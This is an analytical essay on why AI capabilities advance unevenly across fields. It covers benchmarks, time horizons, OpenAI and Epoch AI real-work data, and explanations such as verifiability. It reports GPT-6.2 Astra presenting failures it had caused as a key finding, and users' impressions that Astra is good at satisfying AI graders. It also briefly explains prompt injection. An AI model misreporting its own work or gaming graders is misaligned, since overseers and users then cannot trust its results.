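Most fields have no time horizon, so their latest results come in whatever form was measured. In mathematics, the landmark is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. *AI #196*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), credits the proof to Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Mowshowitz also gives the scores for abstract puzzles in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

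The medical evidence is a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). The driving figure comes from Waymo's analysis of its own robotaxis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The household robot figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

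| Field | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Riemann hypothesis proved | November 2026 | TheZvi |
| Software | Time horizon of up to 27 hours | November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | 79% on the standard setup (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra) | November 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Laboratory and field science | Under 20% at replicating astrophysics papers; 33% on Earth observation questions | AI Index 2026 | R&D World |
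| Medicine | Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it | January 2026 | Gommers and colleagues |
| Driving | 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers | Miles driven to June 2026 | Fortune |
| Household robots | 12% success at real household tasks | AI Index 2026 | Margondai and colleagues |
| Simple perception | Best five models answered 96% to 98% of elementary questions, some with images | November 2026 | Kelly and colleagues |

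The rows use different units, so the column can't be used to rank the fields by speed. A rough way to compare them is by how long AI took to go from well below human performance to matching it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly closed such gaps in one to two years.

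Progress on abstract puzzles has recently been faster. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, the best score on the standard setup was 79%. Developers may work harder on famous tests than on obscure ones, so this gain is probably close to the most AI can improve in eight months.

Progress has been fastest in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 after experts had translated the problems into formal language. A year later Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your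 career?*, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof's computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Contest scores could not have measured this jump because they have a maximum.

A field can progress slowly and still be past the human baseline, as driving shows. Tesla's system was the slowest to improve in METR's comparison, while Waymo's cars, which use a different technology, already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo's technology is still unfinished, and California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure.

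Results in science are mixed. According to R&D World, frontier models beat human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark, but on PaperArena, another research benchmark in the AI Index, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for people with PhDs. In medicine, lack of evidence is as much a problem as lack of ability. A review of more than 500 clinical AI studies found that only 5% used real clinical data. Good trials are also slow. Gommers and colleagues, for example, had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

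The two AI Index rows are the most suspect, because they are the oldest and weaknesses on such lists tend not to last. Margondai and colleagues name ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, as one of the more durable human advantages because frontier systems scored under 5% on it in 2025, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. The astrophysics and household figures could be similarly out of date, although nothing in the table suggests that AI has improved as quickly at physical work as at puzzles.

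### Where time horizons break down

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. They often are, probably because a long task is a chain of steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a chain of 69 steps about half the time. If its error rate halves to 0.5%, it will finish 138 steps about half the time. On this account, the horizon doubles each time the error rate per step halves.

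Video length is only weakly related to how hard a question about the video is for a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this gradual decline, METR calculates that the model would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That would give it a "horizon" of more than 16 hours, though it was nowhere near able to do 16 hours of work. A longer video doesn't necessarily add steps, because the question stays the same length and a person can skip to the relevant part. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions, counting only the stretch of video needed for each answer, and still found almost no relationship between length and accuracy. It leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β, the slope relating success to task length, is below 0.25 for more than half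 the models. A plain percentage is more informative for such benchmarks.

Price predicted model success no better than video length did. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's fee should roughly track the hours it takes. But the fee had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

When a model saturates a test by solving nearly everything in it, the few remaining failures may come from faulty questions or bad luck, and task length stops predicting them. This happened on GPQA, where the strongest models did hardly any worse on slow questions than on quick ones. It also happened on METR's own suite, where Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this made it very hard to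 tell the strongest models apart.

Error bars that wide matter a great deal for a claim about one model, but perhaps surprisingly little for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

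Witkin is much more critical in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's tasks are contrived, that its human testers are a very small, biased sample, and that the graph therefore shows almost nothing of substance. The reanalysis answers part of this criticism, because an error that affects all tasks alike cancels out of the growth rate. But if more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

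The choice of benchmarks is the hardest problem to correct. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Such tests tend to show rapid progress, and a field where no progress is likely for five years may never get a test. The evidence that AI progress has sped up has a similar limitation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

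The measured spread between fields is probably narrower than the real one. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, and no standard benchmark in METR's comparison covered a similar task. The nine benchmarks also did not cover most of the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

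## Checking test results against real work

A time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that AI can take over jobs that last three working days. Even at OpenAI, which has plenty of money, computing power and reasons to automate its own research, agents working alone often fail at tasks that take a few hours. Benchmark results overstate what AI can do in practice more for some kinds of work than for others.

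### What benchmark tasks leave out

Witkin bases part of his criticism on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Every task is scored automatically, which limits how open-ended it can be and how much judgement it needs. The model never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalise a mistake. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how many such features of real work they had. Witkin notes that in 2025 no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

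A benchmark task also has to make sense to someone who knows nothing about the project, while most real jobs depend on background knowledge. A programmer who has worked on a piece of software for a year knows which tests are unreliable and which colleague will object to a change, and probably nobody has written that down where a model could read it. It is also hard to write an answer key for work with the problems that the newsletter Understanding AI describes in real workplaces: it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good.

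Training can widen the gap further. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier results for tasks of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours rested on only 14 samples. The task descriptions were public, and most of the tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI had openly said it was targeting. A developer could therefore benefit without cheating, just by training hard on the kinds of task in the test. METR has since added new tasks, which should help, but developers have the same incentive to train for any benchmark they care about.

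### What agents complete at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed figures on real work. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The averages hide large differences between types of work. Most of the rates below come from OpenAI's summary and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The rates for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, measured from August to October, while the other rows are specific tasks.

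| Work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The bottom row is surprising because programming is among AI's strongest fields on benchmarks, yet agents failed three times out of four at this kind of programming. Someone who saw only a high software score on a capability profile would have expected them to succeed most of the time.

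These numbers are less reliable than METR's. OpenAI estimated both how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and it used whatever work its researchers happened to delegate. METR times people on most of its tasks and gives every model the same tasks. OpenAI's estimates could be too high because, as TechRadar reports, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix. They could also be too low because some requests are ambiguous or impossible but are counted as the agent's failures.

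Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In OpenAI's earlier report, from September and covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A success rate that includes those tasks could therefore be more than double the unaided rate.

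The biggest problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and don't improve. If easy tasks grew from 26% of the work in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate would still rise from 23% to 46%. Changes in the mix of tasks can also make progress look smaller than it is. If success on both kinds of task rose by 20 percentage points, but researchers became more ambitious and cut the easy share from 26% to 10%, the overall rate would reach only 35%, compared with 43% if the mix had stayed the same.

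These numbers are invented, and a shift as extreme as the first seems unlikely in seven months. But it is unclear how large the true improvement is, and whether the measured improvement is too high or too low. OpenAI could largely resolve this uncertainty by publishing each month's success rates for a fixed mix of tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI avoided this problem by choosing the tasks itself. In an early attempt, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get AI to do tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. Epoch AI published the idea as a check that anyone could repeat as models improve.

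Epoch then expanded the exercise, testing six models on 11 tasks from its normal work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against rubrics, or lists of requirements, that it would apply to a human colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

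In the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

Partial credit can mislead. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited their output length so severely that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Much of the experiment may have been competent, but the conclusion was invalid, and readers would have had to inspect the set-up to discover that.

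The November round included two newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

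GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. OpenAI also reported that Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on that exam, yet both versions scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. If Epoch used the same tasks and grading in both rounds, none of that gain carried over.

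Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' reactions to Astra and concludes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. These impressions are weak evidence, but they could explain why the model does better on exams than at Epoch.

Epoch's test covers only one small research organisation with its own house style, and 11 tasks are too few to support fine distinctions. Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping such tasks is sensible, but it holds the average down, so the score could stay flat while AI takes over more of the job.

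### The shadow evaluations

Epoch's tasks are fairly short. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project, using what the team calls shadow evaluations. The team, led from Princeton University, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and researchers who had written the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

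One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, its own computer and web access.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the prose almost impossible to understand. One agent tried a few signals and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

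The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also proposed hypotheses close to the original authors' early ideas and showed no sign of faking results.

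The agents lacked judgement about which ideas deserved more work. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected their drafts in every round and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

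Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that members of the team are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they ran the study. But bias probably doesn't explain the result. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have got them rejected, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software failed in nearly all the same ways.

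Blind peer review would remove some of these biases, but it is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the acceptances.

The study's age is a more serious limitation. Opus 4.8 has had several successors since the summer of 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Until they do, the study is good evidence that a model's skill at engineering and its research judgement can differ, but weaker evidence of how much they differ in current models.

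### Naam's case against the graphs

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses company data to argue against forecasts based on time horizons. The length of task that AI completes 80% of the time is around nine minutes in Google's data and 16 in OpenAI's, after he allows for impossible requests and faulty tools. METR-style horizons estimated from a model's score on Epoch's index are 41 and 33 times longer. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, was more than 100 times too high.

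Naam accepts that exponential growth can wipe out differences like these, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that, at 80% success, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges. It then draws METR's curve through the two success rates for each month.

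| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures should carry little weight by themselves, because they come from a curve fitted to only two points and extended to tasks much shorter than those in either group. But October's 16 minutes happens to match Naam's number, and the table suggests how he and the forecasters could both be right. The length of task that agents complete half the time grew nearly as fast as METR's trend, while the length they complete reliably hardly grew.

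The best reply to Naam is that slow growth at 80% reliability is still growth, and that a high reliability threshold is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest. With METR's typical slope, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length but shortens the 50% horizon by only about a third. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not exceed 80%. Naam corrects for this and finds that his conclusions barely change, but the right size of the correction is uncertain.

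The two sources also measure different things. METR measures how hard a well-specified task a model can do, based on how long the task takes skilled people who are new to the project. Company data show how often an agent delivers what a researcher wanted, in a setting where much of the background is unwritten. Naam himself notes that an expert in the particular field could be as much as ten times faster than METR's testers. The gap at 50% success, between METR's 27 hours and the two hours or so in the table, is about twelvefold. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, most of that gap could come from the difference in speed between those staff and METR's testers.

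METR's messiness ratings give the reply some further support. Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the messier tasks were harder for AI but that success on them improved at a similar rate. This suggests that messiness delays progress rather than stopping it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR has also found AI progress at Anthropic running at roughly twice its earlier rate, which would be odd if agents were of little use in real research.

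Naam is right that horizons are far shorter in real work than on benchmarks. His claim about the pace is much less certain, because it is based on four months at one company whose researchers may have been changing what they delegated.

### Turning a benchmark result into a planning estimate

The discount depends mainly on how much failure is acceptable in the job. The delays below are the time until the horizon on real work reaches today's benchmark horizon, assuming the ratios above hold.

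| What the job needs | Divide the benchmark horizon by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Success half the time, with cheap failures | About 12 | 13 to 18 months |
| Success four times out of five | 33 to 41 | About 18 months if real-work horizons double every 3.6 months; about 8 years if they double every 19 |
| Judgement about what is worth doing | No usable figure | Test the work directly |

If a model has a benchmark horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate, applying the ratio in the first row gives a horizon of two hours on real work. With METR's typical slope, its 80% horizon on the benchmark would be a little under five hours, which becomes seven to nine minutes with the ratio in the second row. The first row applies to an attacker who can keep trying, and the second to a defender who needs reliable results. The ratios come from AI research at two companies, so a planner working on cybersecurity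 or medicine should replace them as soon as comparable data exist. For attackers, the discount may be smaller than the first row suggests, since a break-in is easy to verify.

Deployment figures are the next thing to check, but many of the popular ones measure effort rather than results. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. The company also counts "agent-workdays", each of which is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent produced. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that several agents running at once can therefore add up to days of "work" in an afternoon. Heavy use does show that people find the agents worth having. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. But an agent can be that valuable and still need constant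 supervision.

More useful figures are the unaided completion rate for each kind of task, the share of successes that needed human help, and the hours people spend correcting finished work. All three should cover a fixed list of tasks. Epoch AI has drafted such a list for AI research, with more than sixty tasks in six categories and a rating from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates each task. Other fields could copy the format. The list should keep tasks that AI has mastered, so that progress stays visible.

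The clearest sign that a gap is closing is an organisation handing a task over to AI for good, as Epoch has partly done with basic charts. Another would be the 80% horizon starting to grow as fast as the 50% one, which would mean that agents were becoming dependable as well as more capable. A third would be a model that improves on Epoch's tasks as well as on benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra apparently improved only on benchmarks. For open-ended research, the signs would be an agent that abandons a weak idea in time to pursue a better one, and a paper that the original authors would accept.

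## Explaining why some fields improve faster than others

The leading explanation for AI's uneven progress is that a computer can check the answers in some fields but not in others. This accounts for much of the recent rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but it does not explain all of the unevenness. The top model in Stanford's AI Index still misread clock faces about half the time, even though those answers are as easy to check as sums. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and most tasks involve more than one.

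### How an automatic check becomes a reward

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that every statement in Lean is a "type" and a proof is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A small trusted program called the kernel checks a proof by testing whether the object has the right type. For example, proving that b = a whenever a = b takes one line, which applies a symmetry rule to the assumption. If a model wrote a line that proved something else, the kernel would reject it, however convincing it looked.

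*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that, for training, the result becomes a numerical reward, typically 1 if the finished proof passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose a model attempts a theorem eight times and succeeds twice. One common training method subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each result, so the two successes get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. Training then makes attempts like the successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely, without anyone having to read the proofs.

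If all eight attempts fail, they all score the average, so the model learns nothing. A model that can prove a theorem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but a 63% chance in 1,000. Making 1,000 attempts is practical if each takes a second to check, but not if each takes a month.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned in Lean in roughly this way. It was one of the systems that scored the 28 points at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad. On the hardest problems, it kept training during the attempt, using variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

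Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, a valid proof of the wrong theorem earns the full reward. Outside mathematics, developers also have to build the checker. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Each of its training tasks needs a fixed starting state, an example of the finished state, and a program that returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Writing these by hand is expensive, so the developers automated the work, then tested whether each program captured the instruction. Developers can therefore pay to make some tasks checkable, which may partly explain why computer use was far behind software in 2025 but improving at a similar rate.

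### Karpathy's argument and verifier's law

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, when the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether someone could specify the procedure exactly, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now, he argues, the best question is whether someone can verify the result, because a model can practise any task where it can start again from scratch, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Models can improve at other tasks only if skill happens to generalise to them, or through weaker methods such as imitating people.

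The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a rule. Verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
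- The check closely tracks real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are far harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can make answers easier to check by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key for a contest or a set of tests for a program.

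The acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics fits the argument, although too few benchmarks in other fields cover enough models to show whether the same happened there. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that performance is lagging on hard-to-verify tasks such as strategic decisions. The results of these decisions can take years to appear, and even then it is hard to say which decision caused them. AISI mostly chose experts who think that scaling up language models could be enough for human-level AI, so their agreement that AI lags on such tasks is informative, but they don't represent the whole field.

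Wei's own evidence is weaker. He observes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also points out that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. This leaves few such benchmarks for comparison, and most solved benchmarks would be easy to verify even if verifiability made no difference to progress.

Clock reading is the clearest exception to the verifiability explanation. A program can draw a million clock faces and record the correct time for each. The task appears to meet all of Karpathy's conditions and nearly all of Wei's, yet the top model did far worse than people. Fluent writing is the opposite case. No program can determine whether an essay is good, but GPT-3 wrote well in 2020, when it still couldn't do arithmetic reliably. Verifiability is a good guide to what reinforcement learning can improve quickly, but models learn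 in other ways too, and developers do not train on everything they could check.

### Training data

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI progresses where training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. Most training data record what people did or wrote, not the mental processes that led to it. The paper therefore predicts that models will be unreliable at skills that leave few traces in the data, such as knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, switching strategies, or learning over a lifetime. It proposes collecting large neuroscience datasets to fill this gap.

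Gaps in knowledge could also explain unevenness within a field. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes a model as having "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error. Users can't easily see where the holes are, so a model with excellent average performance can still be hard to use productively.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes three data problems: too little data of a kind that developers already have, data that show a skill performed badly, and data that don't cover the skill at all. More web pages would help with the first problem but not the third.

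Formal mathematics does not fit this explanation neatly. People had written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary mathematical language, but a model can produce its own proofs to learn from if a reliable checker verifies them. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean, and it had to find the proofs itself. A shortage of human examples therefore matters most where there is no easy way to check a model's work.

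### Context that nobody has written down

Toner lists four reasons to expect AI to remain jagged. Tasks differ in how easy their results are to verify, whether people can give the model the context it needs, whether anyone is trying to make the model fail, and whether the work is physical.

Toner's best case for giving a model the context it needs is software, because a code base is text that someone can paste in. She contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. The job is spread over several clumsy web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date. Her colleague has to know which officials can grant an exception, who prefers a phone call to an email, and how to stay on good terms with all of them. Even if someone built a model that could do this at Georgetown, Toner expects they would have to start again at the next university.

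AISI's experts also point out that people learn a job by doing it. Some of them think AI can't take over most office work until models can keep learning after release.

OpenAI's figures on its own research fit this explanation poorly. If written context were decisive, agents should do best at code and worst at dealing with people, but they were far more successful at communication than at writing code to run finished models. That code may depend on unwritten knowledge about OpenAI's hardware, or the communication tasks may have been simple. Either way, it is risky to assume that the code base contains everything a programmer needs.

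### Costly mistakes

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the consequences of errors explain many of the differences between agents that work and agents that don't. He finds an agent that researches a question and writes a report more useful than one that shops online, because he can correct a flawed report, while a wrong purchase costs money.

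Progress is slower where errors have serious consequences, because AI agents have to be more reliable before anyone will use them and also get less practice. Narayanan thinks that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while working inside real organisations, which he calls a speed limit on AI development. Cotra adds that people may not want to be guinea pigs while the agents learn.

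Driving partly supports his view, since a mistake can kill someone and progress has been slow compared with software. But Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the danger of mistakes can slow progress without capping it. Programming shows that how much harm a mistake can do matters less than whether someone can catch it in time. A bug in a bank's software can be ruinous, but an agent can make the same mistake a thousand times on a test copy without harming anyone, which isn't possible with an event like a wedding.

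### Adversaries

Military systems and customer-service agents on the open web face opponents, while a scientist using AI in a laboratory does not. Toner's example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. The agent may then follow them instead of its user's instructions.

Average performance is a poor guide to how well a system withstands attack, because attackers look for the cases where it fails. If a system resists 99.9% of attack attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through. The arithmetic is the same as for the difficult theorem, so being able to retry easily helps an attacker break a model just as it helps a model learn.

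Competition can have a similar effect. Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed skill that AI could master, because success means beating other companies, which can use the same AI. As the tools improve, the standard a company has to meet rises.

Games don't fit the pattern. Chess and Go are purely competitive, yet AI became superhuman at both long before it could hold a conversation. Because the rules of a game are fixed, a program can train by playing against itself millions of times. Attackers on the open web, by contrast, can invent tactics that the training didn't include.

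### Physical work

Wei thinks AI has progressed much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because digital tasks can be repeated faster. Robots are slow and break things, and it is harder to run a thousand copies of the same kitchen than a thousand copies of a program.

Toner is more interested in jobs that seem purely mental but aren't. An event planner can do most of the work online, but will probably do it worse without walking through the venue or knowing the suppliers. The need for hands-on work varies just as much in research. Some kinds of materials science suit automation because a machine can mix a new powder or liquid and measure its properties. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds out why they don't work and tries again.

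Driving is again the exception. It is physical and dangerous and involves many strangers, but AI does it better than most household tasks. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, and a car has only a few controls, whereas a kitchen drawer can contain almost anything. Physical tasks therefore vary widely in difficulty.

### What developers choose to train

Developers can't build training tasks for everything, so they choose which skills to train. According to a summary of an April 2026 talk, reproduced by xskill, Karpathy now adds three factors to his earlier argument about verifiability: how much attention developers give a skill, how well the data cover it, and how much it is worth commercially. He uses chess as an example. Someone at OpenAI had added a large number of chess games to GPT-4's training data, so its much better play than its predecessor's may not have been a sign of greater general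 intelligence. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him from the same talk as saying that users are at the mercy of whatever the laboratories include.

This could explain why models struggle to read clocks, since few customers would pay for that skill. It also fits the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that Epoch AI found in Claude models. But outsiders rarely know what a company trained on, so they can explain any result by assuming that the company worked on the strong skills and neglected the weak ones.

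Developers' choices about what to train models on also can't fully explain why some fields improve faster, because models get better at tasks they were not trained on. In an experiment described below, small models trained almost entirely on mathematics got much better at programming.

### A small network with uneven skills

These explanations are hard to tell apart in a large model, because nobody knows exactly which intermediate facts a task requires or whether the model worked them out. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, October 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial game in which every correct answer is known.

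The game has two layers. In the lower layer, a board contains four records that each place a weight in one of five slots, and the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer depends only on the first slot's total. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The mode sets the odds for the next board. When it is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low, 25% of being middling and 25% of being high. When it is on, the chances are 25% for low, 25% for middling and 50% for high. Tsiokos trained small networks to predict those odds, then measured how much of the lower layer they had learned.

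The networks had learned the parts they needed. A simple test of a network's internal state could recover the total in the first slot for 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, that figure fell during training from 24–37% to 5–10%.

The networks predicted very well on average but failed badly on some specially constructed sequences of boards. The largest errors were about 0.25 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as wrong as possible). The correct odds for the "on" and "off" modes differ by exactly 0.25, so the networks were sometimes as wrong as if they had mistaken one mode for the other. In a later set of runs, 433 of the 473 boards that three networks misread had totals at or next to a cutoff between categories. Only about 4% of all boards are that close to a cutoff.

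Further experiments changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Feed the network's own estimate of the totals into its prediction | Between 1.3 and 17 times fewer misread boards |
| Supply exact totals as plain numbers instead of giving each value its own input | 10 to 317 misread boards instead of 0 to 2 |
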